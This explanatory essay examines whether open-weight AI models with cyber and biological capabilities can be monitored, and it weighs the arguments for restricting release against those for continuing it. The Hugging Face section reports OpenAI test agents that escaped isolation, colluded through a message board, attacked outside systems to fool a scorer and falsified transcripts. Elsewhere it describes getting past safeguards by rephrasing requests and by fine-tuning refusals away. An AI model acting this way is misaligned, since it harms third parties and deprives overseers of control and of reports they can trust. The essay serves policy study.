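# Open-Weight AI Models with Autonomous Cyber and Biological Capabilities: Can They Still Be Monitored?

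## What monitoring means, and what changes when weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it produces for a given input. Anyone who has them can run, study and change the model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI in China have released open-weight models, as have Meta and OpenAI in the United States. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and everyone else uses the model through a service run by the developer or a partner.

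A developer can see what people ask of a closed model, but once it publishes a model's weights, it cannot see what people do with them or take them back. This hardly matters for a model that writes passable essays, but it matters much more for frontier models, the ones at or near the highest capability available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. It also cites security analyses in which AI companies found criminals and state-linked groups already using AI tools in cyber operations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that openness can undermine safety, however good the intentions behind it, if nobody can spot misuse and respond to it.

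### Degrees of openness

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers usually publish the weights but keep back the training code and data. Meta's Llama models come with only the code needed to run them, under a licence that restricts their use. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes openness as a gradient and notes that few developers share everything a strict definition of open source requires.

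Developers give outsiders different degrees of access to their models. Some models never leave the laboratory. Others are available through a chatbot, an app or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. Other developers publish the weights for download, sometimes with the data and code, and with or without licence restrictions. Monitoring depends mainly on whether the weights leave the developer's machines. Publishing the training data as well makes a model easier to study, but it doesn't help the developer see what users are doing.

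### One request through a hosted service

A security tester and an attacker might use the same words to ask a model to find exploitable flaws in server software. The provider therefore has to rely on whatever context it can see to tell them apart.

The provider can see the user's account and, for riskier kinds of work, can ask who the user is and what they do, a practice known in banking as "know your customer". An input filter then checks the user's text for signs of misuse. If the text passes, the model may still refuse, because its developer has trained it to decline certain requests. While the model works, the provider can inspect its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and even its internal computations, and another filter can check the answer before the user sees it. All these measures against misuse are called safeguards, whether the developer trains them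 into the model or runs them around it.

The service can also keep a log, which may matter more than the filters for cyber misuse. A user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several conversations. A filter that judges one message at a time will tend to miss this, but someone reviewing the account's history might notice it, and the provider can then ban the account.

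The provider has two more controls for when something has gone wrong. If someone finds a way around a filter, the provider can fix the filter once for every user, and it can also withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI did the latter in April 2025, restoring the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

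A hosted service gives its provider several chances to notice misuse and a way to fix the gap after missing it, but some misuse still gets through. Bengio and colleagues describe a public exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading models, and conclude that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Providers also see little of what customers do with an answer.

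### The same request on a downloaded copy

If the same person instead downloads an open-weight model of similar ability and runs it on hardware they own or rent, running it does not involve the developer's computers.

| Point of control | What is left of it on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Account | Nothing. The developer may see a download count, but has no customer to identify. |
| Input and output filters | Optional. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, and the user can switch them off. |
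| Trained refusal | Present at download. Fine-tuning can remove it. |
| Log | Only what the user chooses to keep. |
| Ban | Nothing. There is no account to close. |
| Safeguard update | The developer can publish a new version. The old one keeps working. |
| Withdrawal | Hosting sites can delete their copies. Copies on private machines remain. |

The only safeguard contained in the weights is the model's trained refusal. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives deliberate modification, and so far developers have struggled to achieve much of it. Not every user needs the skill to remove a safeguard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, describes how a professional team can strip a model of its safeguards and post the result for ordinary users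 to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

The largest models need a lot of computing power to run and more expertise to fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This limits who can misuse a given model today, but it doesn't help developers see how the model is used, and a well-resourced group with its own hardware is the user they would most want to monitor.

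Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional". A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it can never take them back. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues found that people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Taking a model down still has some effect. Bengio and colleagues think it puts a significant barrier in front of casual misusers, and *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a developer can also make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Neither measure stops a motivated person who saved a copy from using it.

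Stealing a model's weights would have much the same result as publishing them, and could give the strongest closed models to people who face none of a developer's legal or commercial constraints. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so defenders depend on having time to prepare beforehand. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, reaching the same capabilities later. This lag gives defenders time to use the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measures the lag in months.

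### Four activities under one name

A hospital that downloads a model and runs it for its own doctors can monitor it by logging every request, checking whether answers are getting worse and locking out staff who abuse the system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, covers this kind of work. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement of a system in working operation, with categories that range from reliability and service levels to security, legal compliance and effects on human flourishing. All of this is still possible after weights are published, but it is up to whoever runs the copy, and an attacker has no reason to do it.

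In the dispute over open weights, "monitoring" covers at least four activities, which need to be distinguished before anyone can say which of them end when weights are released.

**Watching users** means observing who uses a model and for what, to detect misuse and stop it. This is monitoring in the strict sense, and the only one of the four that can catch a particular person while they are misusing a model. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer do it. Others sometimes can. For example, a company that offers an open-weight model as a hosted service can monitor use through its own accounts and logs, but a user who doesn't want to be watched can run a private copy instead.

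**Testing a model before release** is harder when the weights will be published. Testers can examine a closed model as the provider will run it, filters included, but for an open-weight model they have to ask what it could do after a capable stranger has removed the safeguards and trained it further. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 partly addresses this. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company must test any model it plans to publish with the safeguards of its hosted service removed. AISI goes further and recommends that outside auditors get access to the weights and fine-tune the model adversarially to estimate the worst case. Tests can still miss a dangerous ability, because models have become better at telling a test from real use. If the model is closed, the provider may find the ability later and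 act. Outsiders may well find it sooner if the weights are published, because they can inspect the model directly, but other people will already have copies.

**Tracking copies and modified versions** is mostly a problem that release creates. Researchers are developing ways to mark weights so that copies remain recognisable. They are also working on ways to infer a model's ancestry, such as whether someone made it by fine-tuning a known model or by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. AISI compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, useful even though a determined person can get round them. They can help map publicly posted versions but cannot find a copy on a private disk, and even a complete family tree of models would not show what anyone had used them for.

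**Watching for harm in the world** covers incident reports, intrusion detection by the organisations under attack, and disease surveillance. None of this depends on a developer's servers, so it still works after the weights are published. However, it detects harm only after an attack or an outbreak has begun. Investigators also lose a source of evidence, because the developer of an open-weight model has no usage records to connect an incident to a user.

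### Cyberattack and biology

Autonomous cyber capability is the ability to plan and carry out a multi-step cyberattack without human direction, which takes more than skill at the individual steps. AISI tests individual skills on short tasks and measures autonomy in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in vulnerabilities. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. When a model stalls partway through, it is unclear from the record whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of the longer plan. The ranges also have no active defenders, so a good score is stronger evidence about attacks on poorly defended networks than on well-defended ones.

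Autonomy widens the monitoring gap between hosted and downloaded models. An attack of this length would leave a long trail of requests on a hosted service, and the provider could examine them and stop the attack midway. If the attack ran on a private copy, the developer would see none of it, and the victim might be the first outsider to notice.

In biology, general language models and biological design tools raise different concerns. A general language model can explain published research, suggest a plan or discuss why an experiment failed. The main worry is that it might make up for expertise a person lacks. A biological design tool is a specialised model that learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Somebody with laboratory skills would still have to make and test any sequence or structure it produces, so the worry is more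 that it could extend what trained people can do. The two also need different checks, because a chatbot filter can look for a stated purpose in ordinary language, while a sequence submitted to a design tool may give no indication of the user's purpose.

In both domains, much of the argument depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that provides only what people can already get easily elsewhere adds little risk, though Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases over many releases can add up to a large one.

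People who agree on these facts still disagree about what developers should do. Some think developers must either keep dangerous capabilities out of a model or keep its weights private. Others think open release should continue, because researchers, defenders and poorer countries gain a great deal from it, and attackers could find most of what any one withheld model offers elsewhere. A third group would make release conditional on evidence, as DeepSeek's policy does. TechNode reports that the company may publish weights at the global frontier in a risk area only with documented proof of a sufficient margin below its red lines, the levels of risk it has declared unacceptable.

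## The case for stopping dangerous capabilities before release

The argument for stopping dangerous capabilities before release has no single author. Put together from the writings of people who hold it, it runs as follows:

1. Open-weight models reach the capabilities of closed ones after a short lag.
2. Nobody can undo a release.
3. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.
4. Copies cross borders at once.
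5. So once a developer has published a dangerous capability, no government can monitor its use or recall it.
6. So control has to come before publication.

### Who makes the argument

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and compared it with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On tasks in biology and hacking, it trailed both by a few months. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. On this evidence, a slightly less capable model can pose more risk. Papadatos also doubts that defenders can keep pace, because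 a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital needs longer to adapt.

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.AI shipped it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, got a more mixed result in July 2026. The model blocked some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than American models did, and it allowed help with developing exploits. CAISI also notes that anyone hosting the model can get around its safeguards. The refusal rate therefore matters mainly for people who would give up after a refusal.

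Kim's *The Open-Weight Problem* (2026) gives the clearest short version of this case among biosecurity writers. It describes closed models as "monitorable", "guardrailed" and "non-modifiable", and says open-weight models generally lack all three properties. Kim describes refusal training as a thin layer of behaviour over dangerous knowledge that stays in the weights. She points out that users can strip off this layer, and that further training on specialist literature could make the model better at exactly the tasks that worry biosecurity experts. Yet she concludes only that there should be serious discussion of the conditions under which developers should publish capable models. In a later policy paper, *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), she proposes most of her interventions only if the US government first finds the risk unacceptable, and hopes that better safeguards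 will make them unnecessary.

The two leading American laboratories have given similar warnings in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both would gain commercially from closer scrutiny of open-weight models, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the United States had no detailed standards at the time. The commercial interest is a good reason to be suspicious of the limits a closed laboratory would set on open models, but it has little bearing on whether the numbered claims are true, and SaferAI has no competing model to protect.

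Neither company asks for a general ban on open-weight models. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that these models are very hard to guard or monitor and that nobody can withdraw them. But he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and he wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

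### Barring a release or delaying it

Some people who accept the argument would never let anyone publish a model above a certain capability level, while others would only delay its release.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose sorting models into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and demonstrated safety. A model belongs in the highest tier it reaches on any of these criteria. One that can work for long periods with delegated authority moves towards the top tier even if its capability scores would place it lower. Developers would not publish the weights of top-tier models. Vetted organisations would use these models through hosted services or structured agreements, under their own names and with their use logged. Regulators would administer the tiers.

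How long this bar would last depends on what "frontier" means. Toh and Jain describe the top tier as systems at or near the frontier, which moves as models improve. If regulators took the word literally, a model could be published once enough better ones existed. But Toh and Jain also want tests for dangerous capabilities to count most in setting the boundary, and on that reading a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would stay barred however old it was.

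MacCarthy (2026), who teaches at Georgetown University, argues for a narrower ban in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy thinks banning open models as a class is a terrible idea, but would outlaw any model that fails a mandatory assessment. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a developer suspends or postpones release when a model crosses a red line, pending re-evaluation. The threshold depends partly on how much harm society can absorb at the time, so a capability too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once hospitals have better security or DNA suppliers screen their orders.

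Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 in August 2026 to spend two weeks evaluating its safety with vetted security partners. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release. The developer Thinking Machines also favours staged release. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats release as irreversible and asks beforehand whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem around it is ready.

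The delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has varied widely. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in 2019, and eleven days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss had no delay.

Whether a delay achieves anything depends on what defenders finish in the meantime. In Commey's model, selected defenders get the model early, and they gain an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protection before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute elsewhere. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the window lasts τ years. If both waiting times are independent and exponential, as the model assumes, the chance of a head start is

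μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders take six months on average (μ = 2) and λ is 0.95, Commey's baseline value, a two-week window gives them a head start about 7% of the time. A six-month window raises that to about 52%, and an unlimited one to only 68%, because adversaries are sometimes faster. The values of μ and λ are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates. Still, two weeks looks long enough to test a model but far too short to repair the software it could attack.

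Biological risks strengthen the case for a ban. Amodei worries that a capable enough model might let people quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus, while a defence would take years to build even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right, a delay of a few months might help in cybersecurity but would do almost nothing against a pandemic. Amodei thinks testing, rather than assumption, should settle the question.

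### What the conclusion depends on

The irreversibility of release doesn't by itself prevent a single government from controlling a capability. If every developer able to build a frontier model worked in one country, its government could require a licence before model weights were published. It couldn't recall the weights afterwards, which would be a reason to use that power.

The stronger claim, that no government acting alone can *prevent* a capability from spreading, holds only if at least two countries produce models with that capability. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, argued in 2024 that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict weights too, the risks persist whatever the United States does. Kim judges that the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Commey adds that American chip controls may slow the training of future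 Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Chinese rules on public AI services give Beijing no way to recall copies held abroad.

The numbered argument therefore covers when control could be exercised, but not by whom. Amodei concedes that testing would be effective only if it were global and the Chinese government agreed to it. MacCarthy also calls for cooperation with China, and the Pacific Forum, a policy institute, argues that managing the biological risk from open models is in both countries' interest.

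The number of developers matters as well as the number of countries, because only one developer has to publish a dangerous model for it to become widely available. If five developers can each build such a model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back, the chance that all five do so is only 59%. In practice their choices aren't independent. A developer might hold back because its rivals do, or publish because a rival already has, so the first release could lead to several more.

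Withholding a model can still help when another developer releases a similar one, because people differ in how easily they can find a substitute. Under Commey's baseline rates, if a developer withholds a model, a sophisticated adversary, such as a state agency or a well-funded criminal group, still has a 61% chance of obtaining a comparable one within a year, while an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both groups, immediate release therefore adds more to the defenders' capability. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get a comparable model, so nearly all of the capability they gain would come from the release. Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and finds that each can be the best choice under some plausible assumptions.

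This suggests that withholding is most useful against people who lack resources. That supports the case for it in biology, where the fear is that a model might supply expertise a novice lacks. The case is weaker for the largest cyber-capable models, which need a lot of hardware to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3, and a group that can afford them may have other ways to get what it wants.

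MacCarthy argues that a ban could limit the spread of copies even if it could not stop it entirely, because most people would get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and both are subject to American law. He compares a ban to gun control, which has improved public safety even though some criminals still get guns. This is a good argument that a ban would deter casual misuse. It is weaker for a capability that could cause a pandemic, because a single determined user with a private copy might be enough to start one. MacCarthy also accepts that offshore facilities remain a problem.

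The short lag complicates the case for a bar. It makes the danger urgent, but it also means that withholding one model may achieve little if others will soon match it. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already open, did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Withholding gpt-oss because of its score would therefore have done very little to keep that capability out of circulation. Because small increases in risk can add up, Tse and colleagues want developers to review the total risk periodically.

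The argument also depends on safeguards being removable. If a published model could reliably refuse to help with an attack no matter what its user did to it, there would be much less reason to monitor anyone. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* holds that there is no evidence any new training method will achieve this. Kim is more hopeful about filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Papadatos's rule allows this, since a developer could comply by publishing a model without the dangerous capability.

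The argument also depends on a premise that the numbered list omits, that testers can recognise a dangerous capability before release. Toh and Jain point out that a safety evaluation covers one version of a model and provides little information about the versions other people will make from it. Wrongly approving a model for release would be a permanent mistake.

### The same premises, the opposite advice

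Uren (2026), who writes for the security publication Risky Business, accepts nearly every factual claim in the argument for stopping dangerous capabilities before release, but concludes that governments should stop trying to keep dangerous models away from attackers. The hacking ability of Mythos, a closed Anthropic model, had started a dispute over who should have access to it. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June 2026, Uren argued that open-weight models were improving so fast that the dispute hardly mattered. Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, for example, came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and was competitive with it on structured security tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

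Uren relies mainly on the case of a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, and whose working files OALABS Research obtained. The hacker wasn't an expert, and was careless enough to edit his CV on a server he had compromised. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine. The safeguards on the closed models had done little to stop him anyway. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus nine, and each time he toned down the request and repeated that he had permission to test the system. Uren infers that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. He calls keeping Mythos-level models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run one on their own computer, chiefly by tightening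 security across the public and private sectors.

Some people at the closed laboratories give similar advice. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI employees at the Black Hat security conference predicted constant attacks using open models that no frontier laboratory could contain, and told defenders to speed up. Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI gives its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders first, and that open models are only a few months behind. An industry letter that OpenAI published in August 2026 suggests that the worldwide spread of these capabilities could be a net positive, because no single company should control the future. Stephen Casper, who researches open-weight safety, used the word "inevitable" in the title of his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, but argued that developers can still meaningfully reduce the risk.

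These people disagree with Papadatos mostly about whether enough developers would ever hold back. If they wouldn't, working on a bar takes effort away from defence. The hacking case also weakens the contrast between monitored and unmonitored models, since two hosted services let the man continue for more than 1,000 sessions, but those services could at least keep records for an investigator.

However, "moot" was premature. Uren says that attackers can't simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. The strongest open model that AISI had tested by July performed like closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview that April. Restricting Mythos could therefore still gain some months, and the security work Uren calls for will need that time.

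Uren also writes only about hacking. Once a company knows about a flaw in its servers, it can patch it, often before anyone attacks. There is no comparable fix for a population exposed to a new virus, so giving up on restricting access would do far more harm in biology than in hacking.

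## The case for continued open release

Uren would stop restricting models because he thinks restriction can't work, while others want open release to continue because they think it does good, including for security. They set out much of their case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that more than 200 companies and organisations signed in July 2026. The signatories, who include Google, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face and OpenAI, accept that open weights carry real risks but oppose prohibition.

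The case for open release rests on four claims. The first is that defenders need models they can run and adapt privately. The second is that a new release adds little risk when similar models are already available. The third is that openness spreads power and lets outsiders examine what developers have built. The fourth is that a country that restricts its own developers lets another country's developers take the lead. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software that become more valuable as open models spread, so they have a commercial interest in open release, just as closed laboratories have a commercial interest in opposing it.

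### Models that defenders can run themselves

A lot of security work looks like an attack. Someone using a model to investigate a break-in has to show it the intruder's commands and malicious code, and a filter on a hosted service may well block them. The same evidence often contains passwords and customer records, which a company may not want to send to an outside provider. Running an open-weight model on the company's own machines avoids both problems.

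Tse and colleagues add that local models make defenders less dependent on a few providers, and that red teams (people who attack a system to test it) can use the same public tools as a real adversary. Defenders can also specialise a model for their own purposes. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

The dispute was fairly abstract until July 2026, when somebody broke into Hugging Face, the platform where people download many of the models in question.

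### The Hugging Face break-in

The intruders were OpenAI's own models. According to its technical report, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, without the safeguards it uses in its products, to see their full ability. From 8 July agents found a way onto the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They did this to try to pass the test, although nobody had told them to.

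OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of an error, and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. The investigators found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought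 it would help the group.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a system that sorts security alerts with language models. Its staff then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried frontier models through commercial services, including one from a leading American company, according to Fortune (2026), but the providers' filters blocked the requests. The team then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the AI analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and that none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company's systems during the analysis.

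Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee control over it, because the developer may fail to monitor it and may not be able to trust all the records it checks. The models in this attack were running on OpenAI's own computers, yet OpenAI didn't detect anything suspicious from it until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had published its account. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual network activity during a previous run of the same test, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team assessed, though only on a small scale.

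On the other hand, we know all this because a closed developer had records. OpenAI could work out which agents had done what, and it gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it published its disclosure. If the attacker had been running downloaded weights on private hardware, Hugging Face might never have found out. OpenAI also maintains that its production safeguards, which it had deliberately turned off, would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

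Hugging Face's experience is a strong reason to keep models at GLM-5.2's level available to defenders, but a weaker one for publishing anything much more capable. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the frontier and still good enough to help explain the attack, though Hugging Face doesn't credit it with stopping one. This lesson is narrower than some headlines implied, and Hugging Face itself writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to vet a capable model and set it up on their own machines before they need it. Providers could remove part of the problem by verifying incident responders in advance, but responders would still have to send sensitive data outside the company.

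### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. The claim has some merit because defenders share what they learn. When one company works out how to detect an intrusion, others can copy the method, and a software maker that fixes a flaw fixes it for all its customers. Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated.

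Security researcher Joshua Saxe makes the most developed version of the optimistic argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before anyone else sees it. He also thinks defenders, who are currently losing, have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation with traditional methods.

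Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models because the providers' dedicated teams will watch and block them. He concludes that closed models with strong cyber abilities should be widely available, under monitoring, so that defenders have better tools than attackers. He also wants American labs to publish stronger open weights, though he admits that this would give attackers more capability they could use unobserved.

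The evidence that attackers avoid monitored services is mixed. The hacker in Uren's account relied on two of them. Groups that are more professional may avoid them, as Saxe expects, but that would undermine some of his other evidence. To show that "the sky is not falling", he cites threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. These mostly describe AI improving existing tactics such as reconnaissance and phishing. If the serious attackers have moved to private copies, reports based on hosted services won't cover them. Some of these organisations also investigate intrusions from the victim's side, so the reports are still evidence for his view, though weaker than they seem.

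Saxe's list of what defenders should fix includes administration pages exposed to the internet, accounts without a second login step, and old software with known vulnerabilities. Defenders can find these problems without a frontier model. The fixes exist, but organisations haven't applied them because they lack staff or can't take a system offline. This supports Papadatos's point that hospitals adapt more slowly than ransomware crews. AI can make a patch much easier to write, but someone at the hospital still has to test it on equipment that patients depend on. Having many capable defenders elsewhere doesn't help the hospital much until its own systems change.

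In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes a position between the two. Withers judges that AI had, on balance, helped defenders up to then. By 2018, for example, up to 94% of newly discovered malicious programs could change their own code, which defeats any system that only looks for known patterns, so defenders came to rely on machine learning instead.

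Withers gives three reasons why this might reverse:

- **Cost.** The strongest AI abilities increasingly need a lot of computation each time someone uses them. Suppose a thorough search for flaws costs $1,000 per system (an invented figure). A company with 5,000 systems would pay $5 million to search them all. An attacker could search 20 of them for $20,000, and needs only one flaw.
- **Automation of whole attacks.** Sophisticated operations have required months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which Withers thinks is one reason cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Automation would remove that limit.
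- **Reliability.** An attacker can tolerate a tool that sometimes breaks things. A defender running a power grid can't.

Saxe and Withers disagree less about cost than they seem to, because Saxe counts the resources of all defenders together and Withers looks at one organisation. Saxe's count is the relevant one for flaws in a widely used product, since the maker can search once for everybody. But a company has to use its own budget to find flaws in how it has set up its network.

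The Hugging Face attack, which came ten months after Withers published, was an example of the automation he described. The defender kept up, but it was an AI company with its own hardware and experts. The record up to mid-2026 looks more like Saxe's picture than a collapse of defence, but it is weak evidence about the future because the open models most useful for autonomous attacks are so recent.

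Developers can also help defenders without helping attackers by giving selected organisations early access to a closed model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 when it unveiled Claude Mythos Preview through a restricted programme, according to ORF Middle East. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access* reports that the programme, Project Glasswing, let key institutions look for security vulnerabilities and eventually reached institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea.

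Restricted access seems clearly better than open release for finding flaws in important software, because defenders get the strongest model available before attackers do. An open release reaches both on the same day. But the developer chooses who takes part, and is unlikely to choose a small hospital. A government can also end the arrangement. The same outlet reports that an order from the US Commerce Department later forced a wider cutoff of users outside the United States. An organisation that had downloaded an open model, even a weaker one, would have kept its access.

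None of this applies easily to biology. Anthropic uses biology as its example when it rejects the letter's suggestion that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

### What one more release adds

The marginal-risk argument doesn't need defenders to be winning. It compares the world after a release with the world just before it. Write R(C) for the risk when the best freely available model has capability C. A release that raises this capability from C₀ to C₁ adds

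R(C₁) − R(C₀).

If an equally capable open model is already available, releasing another adds no new capability. This is a good argument for a developer that is catching up. OpenAI was in roughly that position with gpt-oss-120b, since two Chinese open models already did about as well on the biological test.

A developer at the frontier can't use the argument in the same way, because there is no equivalent open model to point to. Moonshot was close to this position with Kimi K3 in at least one field. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of its release, the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building web interfaces. That leaderboard doesn't test hacking or biology, but some developer has to be first in those fields too.

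Such a developer might instead compare its model with closed ones, arguing that attackers can already misuse those, which is sometimes true. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's refusals across many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But developers of closed models can respond to misuse, so the comparison is fair only if attackers can get as much from the closed model over time as they would from a private copy.

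Calling a new model "similar" to an older one can also hide differences that matter. The new model may be no more capable but run on cheaper hardware or refuse fewer requests, and either would put the same capability within reach of more people.

Another problem, raised by Bengio and colleagues, is that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer may publish a model if it adds no more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of some disaster. Ten successive releases that each add 0.8 points would all pass, but together they would raise the chance by eight points. In general, the total increase in risk across all releases is R(Cₙ) − R(C₀). A test that resets its baseline to the latest release does not measure this total.

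A regulator could measure accumulated risk by also comparing each model with what was available on some fixed date, but it is harder to say what a developer should do with the result. If the accumulated risk is already too high and the developer's own model adds almost nothing, withholding that model won't reduce it. Accumulation is therefore a strong reason for a limit that binds all developers, but a fairly weak objection to any single release that matches what is already available.

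When two laboratories are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that holding back would change nothing if the other goes ahead. But if both held back, it might change a great deal. A developer that can't influence the others is right to consider marginal risk, but marginal risk is a poor guide to what developers should agree on.

### Power and outside scrutiny

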